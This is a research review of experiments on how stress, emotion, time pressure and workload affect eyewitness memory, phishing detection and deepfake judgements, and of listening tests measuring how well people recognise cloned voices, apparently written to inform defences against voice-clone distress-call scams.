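Deffenbacher, Bornstein and colleagues (2004), in *A meta-analytic review of the effects of high stress on eyewitness memory*, found that high stress lowered both identification accuracy and recall of details. The average effect was about −0.3 for each, roughly equivalent to a fall from 50% correct to 35%. The fall in Morgan's live line-ups, from 62% to 30%, was about twice as large. In the meta-analysis, stressed witnesses missed the culprit more often in line-ups that included one, but they were not clearly worse at rejecting line-ups that did not.

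The target of a phone call needs more than memory for faces. They also have to hold the story in mind, notice contradictions and think of a way to test it, using abilities that psychologists call executive functions. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) found that stress lowered working memory by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch to another way of thinking, by about 0.3. The average stressed person therefore scored at about the 42nd percentile of unstressed people on working memory and the 38th on flexibility. Stress also reduced the ability to ignore distracting information by about 0.2 standard deviations, but improved the ability to stop an action already under way by about 0.3.

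These effects are modest and do not suggest that fear makes people unable to reason. They are consistent with the finding that the pilots performed about as well on a memory task after a stressful interview as after a relaxed one. However, the laboratory methods are much milder than a threat to a child, so the averages probably understate the effect of a distress call by an unknown amount.

Researchers disagree more about memory for the stressful event itself. *Correcting myths about stress and memory* cites a later meta-analysis by Shields and colleagues, which suggests that stress may improve memory for information related to the source of the stress, if the person encounters that information with little or no delay. Results from line-ups after stress are also mixed, and depend partly on whether witnesses see the faces together or one at a time.

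Marr and colleagues (2021) surveyed 73 memory experts in *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory*. Among those who study basic memory processes, 78% agreed that stress during an event improves memory for it, compared with 32% of those who study eyewitnesses. Basic researchers often use simple material such as word lists, whereas eyewitness researchers tend to use faces and crimes. However, 81% of the basic researchers and 95% of the eyewitness researchers agreed that very high stress makes eyewitness testimony less accurate.

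### Videos that viewers knew to be fake

If people infer where information came from, telling them the source should correct the inference. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, participants watched a video, apparently from a hidden camera in a bar, in which an actor posing as a local official admitted taking a bribe. The researchers had swapped another actor's face onto his. In the third, an AI-generated vegan influencer confessed to eating meat.

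Before the video, some participants read a specific warning that it had been identified as a deepfake, others read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read nothing. In the first two experiments, a control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession. The table shows the share of participants who thought the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Fake, no warning | Fake, general warning | Fake, specific warning | Confession inaudible |
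|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bribe) | not tested | not tested | 53% | 12% |
| 2 (bribe) | 86% | 63% | 47% | 10% |
| 3 (eating meat) | 88% | not tested | 56% | not tested |

The specific warning removed much of the video's influence, but about half of viewers still relied on it. Some of these viewers may not have believed the warning, so the researchers looked separately at people who had received a warning and said that the video was fake. Between 45% and 54% of this group still used the video to conclude that the person was guilty.

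Many viewers also relied more on what they saw in the video than on the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the specific warning judged the video fake. Of those 52, 62% pointed to something in the video, such as a visual flaw, and only 42% mentioned the warning. Relying on visible flaws will serve people badly as those flaws disappear. In an earlier experiment, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), a warning label did not help viewers look more closely and find the irregularities themselves. A label's success may depend on whether viewers trust whoever issued it.

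The general warning lowered ratings of guilt after the real confession as well as the fake one. On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings fell from 2.2 to 1.5 after the real confession and from 2.1 to 0.7 after the fake one. The warning did not make people more likely to say that either video was a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings because they may make people cynical about all video.

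The specific warning could also mislead. When the researchers attached it to the real confession, the share of people who thought the official guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. A guilty person could benefit in the same way by calling a genuine recording fake.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in two experiments of 1,250 people each, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. Participants read about a hit-and-run, and all but a control group then watched a deepfake video of a witness naming a local politician as the driver. Some viewers first read a warning that the video was a deepfake and its content was likely to be false. They blamed the politician less than unwarned viewers did, but significantly more than the control group did.

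The researchers then tried to make the witness less believable. They expected an Indian accent to lower trust among British participants, but it raised trust slightly, possibly because listeners notice flaws in synthetic speech more easily in a familiar accent. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness as either a respected doctor or a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The negative introduction and the warning together cut the video's effect by only about half.

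Both sets of results are weaker because the stories are fiction. A participant might reason that the official in the story probably did take the bribe, since otherwise there would be no reason to make the video. Some remaining suspicion is also reasonable after a warning that a claim is "likely" to be false. In the bribery experiments, the average warned viewer rated the official's guilt between "impossible to say" and "maybe yes", which is mild suspicion and far from a decision to send money.

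Even so, the experiments bear on the fourth step of checking, which is acting on the result. Jennifer DeStefano heard during her call that it was a known scam, but she still believed that kidnappers had her daughter. The experiments make her reaction look less unusual, although it was much stronger than the participants' reactions. Spearing and colleagues suggest that a correction leaves a gap in a person's understanding of what happened, and that people keep using the false information to fill it. A warning that a voice is fake leaves the parent wondering where the child is. A callback that reaches the child also answers that question, which may be why DeStefano and Del Mastro stopped believing the callers once they knew their daughters were safe.

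### How far the findings apply to a call

The survival-school studies and a distress call differ most in what people have to recognise and when. Trainees met a stranger while under stress and tried to recognise that person a day or more later. A parent on the phone is under stress while comparing the voice with a memory built up over years, mostly in calm conditions, and has seconds to decide.

*The effects of stress on eyewitness memory* reports that, across fields, stress during recall generally impairs memory, although few researchers have tested this with eyewitnesses. That finding is more relevant to a call than the 30% from the live line-ups. Familiar voices may also be much harder to forget than a stranger's face, so the listening tests with cloned voices are a better guide to whether a parent would notice a fake voice.

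The conditions also differ in severity. The trainees were short of sleep and food, and instructors hit them, but they knew they were on a course and that it would end. Del Mastro was in her own home when the call began, and she thought her daughter might die. No experiment could ethically reproduce that belief, so nobody can say whether she or the trainees were under greater stress.

The findings about memory apply more directly as a call goes on. By the fourth hour, Del Mastro's belief rested largely on her memory of a few sobbing phrases from that morning, and a man had been telling her about Sarah for most of the time since. This resembles what happened in the isolation cells, where a researcher showed trainees the wrong man's photograph and asked about their interrogator just after a frightening interrogation. A target who judges the call by recalling how the voice sounded may be relying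 on a memory the caller has already shaped, a problem that phoning the relative avoids.

The same problem affects what victims say later. Someone who learns from the police or a reporter that criminals probably cloned the voice may come to remember it as a closer match than it was. Someone ashamed of being deceived may also have a reason to remember it that way. Surveys that ask victims whether a scam used AI are open to the same error.

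Morgan and colleagues recommend that police and doctors record interviews on video and ask open, non-leading questions. The advice also suits a bank clerk or relative who suspects that a frightened customer is on the phone to a criminal. For example, asking the customer what the caller said, word for word, may show that the caller gave no name until she supplied one, whereas asking how long the kidnappers have had her daughter would reinforce the caller's story.

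## Anger, excitement and time pressure in fraud experiments

The survival-school trainees had to remember a face, not judge whether an offer was honest or part with money. Other researchers have made people excited or angry, hurried them or overloaded them with work, and then shown them fraudulent messages. The emotions in these experiments are much weaker than the fear of a parent who thinks a kidnapper has their child, but the researchers knew which messages were false, and most could compare people under pressure with people who were not.

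### Misleading advertisements after a rigged game

In *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017) tested 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40. They randomly assigned each person to become excited, angry or neither. Everyone played a computer game in which they pressed a key when a star appeared, and won or lost money depending on their speed.

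The researchers rigged the game so that players in the excitement group lost a large sum, such as $5, early in each round and then won small amounts while hearing clapping or a cash register. Players in the anger group won the large sum first and then gradually lost money while hearing booing and buzzers. Players in the neutral group won or lost very little, in silence.

After each of eight rounds, players spent 30 seconds looking at an advertisement that the FTC had classed as misleading. One promised a large improvement in a car's fuel economy, and another was for diet pills that supposedly removed the fat from food. Players rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed a particular claim. They also rated how likely they would be to buy the product if it were available locally and cost did not matter.

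The table shows how far the excited and angry groups' ratings differed from the neutral group's, in points on the seven-point scale. The figures for younger adults are sums of coefficients in the published analysis.

| Group | Intention to buy, excited | Intention to buy, angry | Belief in the claim, excited | Belief in the claim, angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults | +0.55 | +0.63 | −0.18 | −0.03 |
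| Younger adults | +0.43 | +0.35 | +0.32 | +0.50 |

Excitement and anger both raised older adults' intention to buy by a statistically significant amount, from a starting point of about 2.8. Neither emotion made the advertisements more believable to them.

The older adults' belief in the advertisements did not rise along with their willingness to buy. They seem to have kept whatever doubts they had but given them less weight. The common explanation that criminals stir up emotion because upset people cannot see through a lie therefore seems incomplete. Of the four steps of checking, the first, doubting the message, survived, and the failure came later. A warning that an offer may be false would then do little, because the person already has that doubt. A delay might do more. Kircanski and colleagues advise people to wait until they are calm, and to resolve before any high-pressure sale to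 put off the decision until the next day.

The evidence for this reading is weaker than it looks. Participants could not check the claims, so the experiment cannot distinguish failing to decide to check from failing to act on the result. The estimates of belief are also imprecise. Among older adults, the margins of error allow for a rise in belief of 0.4 to 0.5 points, not much less than the rise in their intention to buy. Belief rose among younger adults, though not significantly, so arousal may have worked partly through belief in that group.

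Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues, in *Heightened Emotional States Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older Adults*, a policy brief based on the same experiment, reported that arousal affected older adults but not younger ones. The brief used only the first four rounds, when emotions were strongest. The journal article used all eight and gives less support to an age difference. Younger adults' intention to buy rose less than older adults', and not significantly, but the difference between the age groups was not significant either. With 20 to 26 people in each combination of age and emotion, the experiment could not distinguish a somewhat smaller effect in younger adults from no effect.

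The groups were small partly because the main analysis covers only the 139 people (71 older and 68 younger), of the 231 who finished, whose feelings had responded as intended. This exclusion is a more serious problem than the group sizes, because dropping people for how they reacted can undo the similarity that random assignment creates between groups. Someone who gets excited about winning 50 cents may also get excited about a diet pill. When Kircanski and colleagues included everyone, the effect weakened. They took this as a sign that arousal was the cause, which is reasonable, but the effect would also weaken if the people who responded were more impressionable. Those who responded as intended did not, however, differ from the others on any measure taken before the game.

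The researchers showed no honest advertisements, so excitement and anger may have made people more willing to buy anything, without making them worse at telling good offers from bad. The purchases were hypothetical, and the instruction to ignore cost removed the main reason to refuse.

The researchers did not try to frighten any group. The "angry" players rated only how negative and how aroused they felt, so even their anger is inferred. Kircanski and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by the psychologist Jennifer Lerner and others in which anger made people more optimistic about risks and more willing to take them, while fear had the opposite effects. Applying their own result to a frightened parent therefore requires the further assumption that strong arousal matters more than the emotion that produces it.

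### Deadlines

Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud*, recruited 170 people, most of them educated to undergraduate level, through the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Each person saw 16 scenarios, half fraudulent and half legitimate. Half of the scenarios offered a gain, such as an unexpected prize, and half threatened a loss, such as a problem with an account.

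For half the participants, each page moved on automatically after a time limit. The limit was the average time unhurried participants had taken on the same question, rounded up, so a 36-second average became a 40-second limit. Even with this much time, the hurried group was worse than the unhurried group at telling fraudulent scenarios from legitimate ones, with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.70 against 2.49.

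These figures seem large compared with those from other studies, apparently because each is the sum of two scores, one for gains and one for losses. The average d′ across the two was about 0.85 with a deadline and 1.25 without. People with no bias towards answering "real" or "fake" would therefore get about 66% of judgements right with a deadline and 73% without.

The deadline made people worse at judging threatened losses but had no significant effect on their judgement of promised gains. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a promise of free money is a strong clue to fraud that people catch even in a hurry, whereas a threatened loss contains no such clue and takes longer to think through. Their example of a threatened loss is a caller who poses as the police, accuses the target of money laundering and demands a transfer to a "safe account". The distress call also threatens a loss.

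Each person judged only four fraudulent and four legitimate scenarios of each type, so an individual's d′ is a crude measure. The paper also gives two contradictory descriptions of its rating scale. This contradiction seems to be a writing error, because people's average scores were well above zero and reversed scoring would have made them negative.

Time pressure had a smaller effect in a study that used more messages. Jones and colleagues, cited earlier, showed 18 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones to 224 students and staff, whose average age was 19. One group had five minutes in total, about eight seconds per email. The others worked at their own pace and took 10 to 15 minutes. Sensitivity, which measures how well people told the two kinds of email apart, was 1.00 for the hurried group and 1.19 for the others. For a person with no bias toward either answer, these scores correspond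 to roughly 69% and 72% correct.

Even with plenty of time, people judged the emails poorly. Overall accuracy was 68%, and only one person caught all 18 phishing emails. Most people accepted fakes with FedEx, Amazon and PayPal branding, and rejected two genuine emails that looked unprofessional. Extra time to study a message's appearance is of limited help when that appearance is misleading.

Both experiments found that time pressure lowered sensitivity, so a warning to be suspicious would not restore it. But participants were asked to look for fraud, whereas someone hurrying to answer a real email may never consider whether it is fake.

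### Workload and memory load

In *The Impact of Workload on Phishing Susceptibility*, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024) hid phishing emails among ordinary work. Their 26 participants stood in for a sick colleague who was organising an event, and filled in a spreadsheet using emails from the colleague's inbox. Each participant did two 15-minute sessions, one with 15 emails and one with 30, and each session included two phishing emails. Participants were told to report suspicious emails, but not that the study was about phishing.

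The heavy session put people under strain. They averaged 11 seconds on each email, compared with 21 in the light session. Among the 14 people whose wristbands gave usable data, peaks in skin conductance, a sign of arousal, rose from 3.6 to 5.3 per minute. Fewer people clicked on phishing links or attachments in the heavy session (8) than in the light one (12), the opposite of what Zhuo and colleagues expected. The difference was not statistically significant, and with 26 participants, the study could have detected only a large one.

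In the heavy session, all eight clicked on the phishing email that seemed relevant to their task, and nobody clicked on the irrelevant one. In the light session, 11 clicked on the relevant email and 5 on the irrelevant one. Busy people seem to have skipped emails that did not look relevant to their work. More than half of the participants said afterwards that they had ignored at least three of the four phishing emails because they seemed irrelevant. One person who finished a light session early went back to the leftover emails and clicked on phishing links.

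A person who ignores a fake email is protected without checking it. That protection disappears when the fake concerns what the person cares about most at that moment, as a call about a kidnapped child does. The pattern fits arousal-biased competition, in which arousal strengthens whatever already has priority, but it comes from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for the number of tests.

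Few people in either session checked emails well. None mentioned looking at the web address behind a link. Four said they would find out whether an email was legitimate by clicking on links or attachments without much thought.

Having to remember something while judging emails seems to harm phishing detection more than having many emails to deal with. *Phishing detection in multitasking contexts* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found in two online experiments that people detected phishing less accurately under a heavier memory load. The 977 participants memorised numbers or work details while looking out for phishing messages, according to Binghamton University's *Phishing emails and multitasking don't mix, new study shows*.

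The size of the effect is less clear. The university reported that accuracy had "plummeted" but gave no figure. Mr Branding's *Under Pressure, Even Trained Users Miss the Signs of Phishing* (2025), a blog post made with the help of generative AI, gives a coefficient of −0.124 with a p-value of .049. If the post copied these numbers correctly and the coefficient is on the usual standardised scale, the effect was small and only just reached the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

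Lu and colleagues also tested a short reminder to watch for phishing. It improved accuracy and offset part of the harm from the memory load. The reminder helped more with emails that promised a reward than with those that threatened a loss. Parker (2025) reports in *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds* that people scrutinized threatening emails without being prompted.

That seems to conflict with Lyu and colleagues, whose participants were worse at judging threatened losses. Binghamton University's account contains the same conflict, since it reports that threats often make people vigilant but quotes a co-author who calls threat-based messages the hardest to detect. Both could be true. A threat may make people look harder at a message, but they may still be unable to tell whether it is genuine if it contains no signs of fraud, because banks and employers also send real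 warnings about closed accounts and missed deadlines.

### Stress before or after the click

Workplace surveys have linked stress to phishing, but the phishing may cause the stress. Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Stress*, studied a manufacturing company that sent fake phishing emails to more than 16,000 employees. About 27% clicked on the link and 18% reported the email. Those who clicked were told it was a test and offered a short lesson, while those who reported it were congratulated. Both groups then received a questionnaire, which 309 clickers and 99 reporters completed.

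| Question | Clicked | Reported the email |
|---|---|---|
| Stress right now (1 to 10) | 5.40 | 3.39 |
| Stress on an average working day (1 to 10) | 5.50 | 4.81 |
| Confidence in dealing with phishing (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 4.10 |

The people who clicked were clearly more stressed when they answered the questionnaire. Stress may have made them more likely to click, or learning that they had failed a test may have made them stressed, while a congratulatory message may have relaxed the others. The researchers did not measure stress before the email arrived, so they could not tell which came first.

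The clickers' stress was almost the same as on a normal working day, whereas the reporters' was 1.4 points lower than normal, so most of the gap comes from the reporters being unusually calm. Either being calm helped them notice the fake, or catching it made them feel better. When Schöps and colleagues asked people to compare their stress with how they had felt just before, clickers said it had gone up a little and reporters said it had gone down by about as much. This suggests that some of the difference arose after people clicked or reported, but the comparison relies on their memory of their own mood.

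Clickers scored 0.7 points higher on the ordinary-day question, but the researchers treated the difference as not significant (p = .050). The result is consistent with either a modest tendency for stressed employees to click or no tendency at all. Only about 5% of the people who clicked or reported filled in the questionnaire, and those most upset by the test may have closed the page instead.

### Negative emotions that led people to stop

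The strongest evidence against a simple link between bad feelings and bad judgement comes from an experiment in Finland, reported in *I didn't know I would be this excited not to be scammed* (Weidhaas, von Preuschen and Distler, 2026). Each of the 41 participants spent up to an hour alone in an office, playing an event coordinator on the first day of a new job. They had ten tasks and the promise of a bonus for careful work. A phishing email arrived between the sixth and eighth tasks. The researchers watched by webcam from another room, and afterwards asked each participant what they had felt and thought at each moment.

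Twenty-two participants recognised the email as phishing and did not click. Seven ignored it without recognising it, eight clicked but entered nothing on the fake website, and four entered their data. The researchers concluded that negative emotions had led people to stop and detect the fake. Many said they sensed that something was odd and then used methods they had learned in training, such as checking the sender's address. The four who entered their data treated the email as a problem to solve, and two of them felt a sense of accomplishment afterwards.

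This result deserves weight because the setting was more natural than in most of the other experiments. Nobody had asked the participants to look for fakes, and their emotions came from the email itself, not from a game played beforehand. The result also fits Wash's interviews with IT experts, who noticed something odd in an email before they grew suspicious, so unease can prompt a check.

The same study also contains evidence that negative emotions lead people to comply. Thirteen of the 22 detectors experienced the email as an interruption, but so did 7 of the 8 people who clicked and then stopped, so an unpleasant interruption did not distinguish the two groups. Their beliefs about its cause may have, since 5 of those 8 clickers, and 2 of the 4 people who gave data, became convinced that the problem came from their own mistake.

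Aalto University's *Emotions help explain why people click phishing emails* reports that some participants clicked because they feared an angry manager or their colleagues' opinion, even though they knew the job was part of a study. Raphael Weidhaas, the study's lead author, says in the article that anxiety, worry and nervousness do not help people recognise a scam. The negative feeling that helped seems to have been closer to irritation or suspicion than to fear.

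The researchers did not assign emotions at random and asked about feelings after participants had learned about the phishing email, so someone who caught the fake may remember a vague annoyance as suspicion. The recruitment notice described a study of emotions in cybersecurity, which probably made some people more alert than they would be at work. The email was also mild, with phrases such as "your task is almost complete", and nobody's safety was at stake.

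### When fear helps and when it hurts

Fear of being deceived seems to help, while fear of what will happen if the person disobeys a genuine message seems to hurt. A small calculation shows why. Let *d* be the probability the person gives to the message being fake, *L* the loss from obeying a fake, and *H* the harm the person expects from pausing to check a genuine message. A check is worth making when *d* × *L* is greater than (1 − *d*) × *H*, which means *d* must be greater than *H* / (*H* + *L*).

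The sums below are invented, and they put money, embarrassment and danger on one scale.

| Situation | *L* | *H* | Doubt needed to justify a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd email at work, employee calm | 500 | 50 | 9% |
| Same email, employee afraid of fraud | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
| Same email, employee afraid of an angry manager | 500 | 1,000 | 67% |
| Distress call, parent told that checking will get the child hurt | 2,000 | 100,000 | 98% |

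The two frightened employees could be equally aroused and equally suspicious, each seeing, say, a 30% chance that the email was fake, but only the one afraid of fraud would check it. The other would be too afraid of the manager. For the parent, even strong doubt would not justify a check that the kidnapper might discover. This reasoning explains how a threat can stop a check without making the story more believable, a pattern that Deborah Del Mastro's account suggested, although nobody calculates the odds during a call and a person in a panic may not weigh anything at all.

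Criminals can raise *H*, the apparent burden of checking, with no effort by ordering the target to stay on the line or tell nobody. A safeguard can lower it by making the check quick or invisible to the caller, so that even a slightly doubtful parent has no reason to skip it.

Fear may also change *d*, but the evidence on the direction is mixed. Lu and colleagues found that a threat can prompt closer scrutiny, while Lyu and colleagues found that a deadline attached to the threat can remove the time needed for it. Fear is probably an advantage when there is no deadline and the person knows a simple test and can carry it out safely, but distress calls are designed to remove all three conditions.

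No experiment has varied what people were afraid of while holding the strength of the fear constant. A researcher could test the difference by sending the same phishing email to two groups of employees, after warning one about recent fraud and the other about the penalty for late replies. For now, the distinction rests on interviews with a few dozen people and on reasoning like the calculation above.

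### What phishing training changes

Employers usually respond to these weaknesses with training, often in the form used at the manufacturing company, where an employee who clicks on a fake phishing email sees a lesson. Schöps and colleagues cite some studies that reported lower click rates after such campaigns and others that found no benefit. They single out a large, long-running study by Lain and others in one organisation, which found that the lessons shown after a click made employees more susceptible to phishing and that the campaign gave people a false sense of security.

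Part of the disagreement may come from how companies collect the data. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* that a click triggers the training, so it goes to employees who have already shown they are susceptible.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that in a company of 1,000 employees, 200 careless ones click on half of all phishing emails, the other 800 click on one in ten, and the training has no effect. In the first campaign, 100 careless and 80 careful employees click, and all 180 receive the training. In the second campaign, about 58 of them (32%) click again, compared with about 122 (15%) of the 820 untrained employees. The training looks harmful when the two groups are compared, but very effective when the trained group's 32% is compared with the first campaign, in which all 180 clicked.

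Unless a company chooses at random which employees to train, a falling click rate among trained employees is weak evidence that the training works, and a high click rate is weak evidence that it does harm.

Employees' opinions are not a reliable guide to whether such a campaign works. Of the 268 people at the manufacturing company who gave usable written answers, 84% thought the campaign was effective, most often because it raised awareness. But in interviews, six of 21 employees said that people soon forgot what they had learned. The fraud experiments suggest why people can become more aware without behaving differently. A lesson about sender addresses helps people who are already suspicious, as it helped the detectors in Finland. It does not make checking easier for someone who fears the manager, or give more time to someone with a deadline.

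The timing of the lesson may also make it less effective. It appears just after people learn that they have failed, when they may be embarrassed or stressed, and Schöps and colleagues cite laboratory research in which stress during learning impaired memory for new material. Nine per cent of the clickers who wrote comments described losing confidence in their ability to spot phishing, and one felt "worthless within the company". A review that Schöps and colleagues cite identified confidence as the only personal characteristic linked to secure behaviour online.

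The short reminder that Lu and colleagues tested worked differently, because it reached people just before they judged the emails and required no learning. An employer could put the same prompt in an email program, although people may stop noticing one that appears every day. Weidhaas proposes that employees analyse real phishing emails with an IT expert and feel free to ask a colleague about a suspicious message, but his study tested neither idea. Asking a colleague has an advantage over most training because it brings in someone the message has not frightened.

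## Listening tests with cloned voices

The fraud experiments put people under pressure, but nearly all the messages they used were written. Researchers who study cloned voices have mostly played short clips to calm volunteers who know that some are synthetic, and counted how often the volunteers are right. These tests measure how well people recognize cloned voices without the fear or hurry that affects this ability on a real call.

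### Accuracy in 2021 and 2026

The largest test is an online game open to anyone. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players. In each round, a player heard one English clip, which they could replay as often as they liked, and answered "real" or "fake". The game then showed the right answer. The fakes came from 138 systems, some that read text aloud in a synthetic voice and others that turn one person's speech into another's. The game played fewer clips from systems whose fakes players found easy to spot. An earlier version in 2021 had 472 players and 13 systems.

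Players in the 2026 study identified 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in 2021. Accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. A detection program that judged the same clips was right 94.5% of the time.

The hit rate was 0.729 in 2021 and 0.712 in 2026. The false alarm rate was 0.273 and 0.359 in the same years. These rates are enough to calculate sensitivity and criterion.

- 2021: d′ = *z*(0.729) − *z*(0.273) = 0.61 + 0.60 ≈ 1.2, and *c* ≈ 0
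- 2026: d′ = *z*(0.712) − *z*(0.359) = 0.56 + 0.36 ≈ 0.9, and *c* ≈ −0.1

Sensitivity fell by about a quarter, and players became slightly readier to say "fake".

Müller and Choong conclude instead that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before but have come to distrust recorded speech in general. If only distrust had changed and sensitivity had stayed at its 2021 level, players who rejected 35.9% of real clips would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71%. Nearly all of the drop in average accuracy, from about 73% to 68%, comes from lower sensitivity. The added distrust explains only why the extra errors fell on real speech.

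The calculation is rough because it pools very different people and systems. Players caught 61.3% of fakes from commercial services and 65.9% of fakes from systems built like the language models behind chatbots, but more than 75% of fakes from several older designs. Commercial services are probably a better guide to what a criminal would use, because they are easy to buy. Players' sensitivity to fakes from these services was about 0.6.

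Even at the overall 2026 rates, a listener who screened the 1,000 calls in the earlier example, 10 of them fake, would catch 7 of the fakes and reject about 355 genuine callers.

### Why people reject real voices

Growing distrust is one possible reason why players rejected more real speech in 2026. Another is that how real a clip sounds depends on the other clips in the test. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, showed this by accident. They played the same 40 recordings of real people to two groups of 50 listeners. One group heard them mixed with synthetic voices that did not imitate anyone in particular, and called 81% of the real recordings human. The other group heard them mixed with clones of the same 40 people, and called only 62% of them human. A third group heard all three kinds of voice and called 72% of the real recordings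 human.

The gap between the first two groups is 19 points, more than twice the fall that Müller and Choong found between 2021 and 2026. The researchers collected the data from both groups on the same day, so general trust in recordings had no time to change. Lavan and colleagues suggest that convincing clones make listeners second-guess themselves. The 2026 game contained many more convincing fakes than the 2021 version, so it could have had the same effect.

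The proportion of fakes may also have mattered. Müller and Choong set the chance of a real clip at one half, but their published accuracy figures are consistent with each other only if about 65% of the judgements were of fakes. Because the game gave the answer after every round, players could have learned that most clips were fake and sensibly adjusted their answers. The same may have happened in the 2021 study, but accuracy on real and fake clips was too similar there to calculate the proportion of fakes. The real recordings also changed, since two of the three collections they came from appeared after the 2021 study.

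Trust in real speech may well have eroded, but a fair test would play the 2021 clips to new listeners.

### Clones of particular people

A criminal who imitates a relative needs a voice that sounds both human and like that relative. Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested these qualities separately in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), using the voices of 220 Americans that they cloned with the commercial service ElevenLabs.

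In the first test, 304 people heard two clips in a row and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices were synthetic. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the typical listener said "same" every time. When one was real and the other was that person's clone, the typical listener said "same" 83% of the time. The researchers also paired each speaker with the most similar-sounding other person in the collection, and for those pairs the figure was 11%.

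In the second test, 300 people judged single clips as real or synthetic. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. The table compares these results with those of the other two studies. The d′ values in the last column come from the published rates, except for the experiments by Lavan and colleagues, who calculated d′ themselves.

| Test | Fakes called fake | Real voices called real | d′ |
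|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong, 2021 game | 73% | 73% | 1.2 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game, all systems | 71% | 64% | 0.9 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game, commercial systems | 61% | 64% | 0.6 |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 61% | 67% | 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 42% | 62% | 0.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones, generic and real voices | 30% (clones only) | 72% | 0.1 |

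Listeners had some ability to spot clones in Barrington and colleagues' study but almost none in Lavan and colleagues', though both studies used the same company's quick cloning tool. Editing probably explains much of the difference. Lavan and colleagues used single sentences read aloud, removed breaths and background noise from both real and cloned clips, and regenerated any clip in which they heard an obvious flaw. Barrington and colleagues left such sounds in and included people talking freely. Every listener in their test correctly identified the same six clips, all of them real, which contained mouth clicks, background noise and plenty of "um"s.

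Barrington's listeners also did better on longer, unscripted clips. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones, and 83% for clips in which someone read a question and then answered it. The unscripted clips tended to be longer, so the researchers could not tell whether length or spontaneity mattered. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. This might work on a fake bank official, but in a distress call the supposed relative says a few words before a captor takes over, so the target has little chance to ask anything.

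Listeners in these tests also judged only strangers' voices, so the tests didn't measure how well people judge voices they know. The clones date from 2024, and cloning tools have improved since.

### Scam scripts, trust cues and a second task

Most listening tests use neutral sentences. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the openings of scam calls about bank fraud, unpaid tax, a lottery and a prize. Two human speakers and two generic synthetic voices each delivered their scripts once calmly and once urgently. Twenty-two Americans judged all 16 clips as human, AI or "unsure", and got 37.5% right.

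The researchers call this worse than guessing, but they counted every "unsure" as an error, and someone choosing at random among three answers would score 33%. Their estimate of sensitivity, which is close to zero, summarizes the result better, although it is based on four voices and few listeners.

Listeners in the study took hesitations, uneven pace and emotion as signs of a human speaker, although the researchers had written "uh"s and "um"s into the scripts for both the human and the synthetic voices. Listeners judged all four urgent synthetic clips to be human more often than AI, but only two of the four calm ones. With so few clips this is only a hint, but it suggests that emotional voices, like those in distress calls, seem more real to listeners.

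In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) tried to change how much listeners trusted what they heard. They asked 47 Americans to act as moderators for a social media platform and mark any part of a recording that sounded synthetic. Some read that they were evaluating a promising new technology, and others read that a malicious group was targeting the platform. Before each clip, participants saw either a pleasant or an unpleasant photograph. Half of the clips, chosen at random, carried a label saying they came from a verified source.

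None of this reliably changed how much synthetic speech people found. Listeners left 96% of the authentic speech unmarked, but marked only 8% of the length of the fully synthetic clips. The 8% figure overstates their failure, because a person who marked one suspicious word got almost no credit for the rest of the clip. When the researchers combined everyone's markers, the group had marked part of each of the five fully synthetic clips, but none in full. Listeners also rated synthetic voices lower in quality, so they seem to have sensed a difference without concluding that the speech was fake.

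The study with photographs is one of the few to combine emotion with a listening test, but it provides little evidence about fear. The researchers chose strongly arousing pictures for both groups, so the study can compare the effects of pleasant and unpleasant arousal, but it can't show the effect of arousal itself because nobody saw calm pictures. People did spend about half a minute less on clips that carried the label, although the label had no connection with whether a clip was real.

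*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* tested 30 people with clips of four well-known newsreaders and of clones that the researchers had made from online videos. For half of the clips, the listeners also watched digits change on a screen every 0.8 seconds and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. They were right 68% of the time without the digits and 66% with them.

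A rough calculation from the published spread of scores gives a margin of five or six points either way on that two-point difference. The results are therefore consistent with no effect, a small improvement, or a loss of about seven points. Scores on cloned voices did vary more from person to person when people had to watch the digits on the screen.

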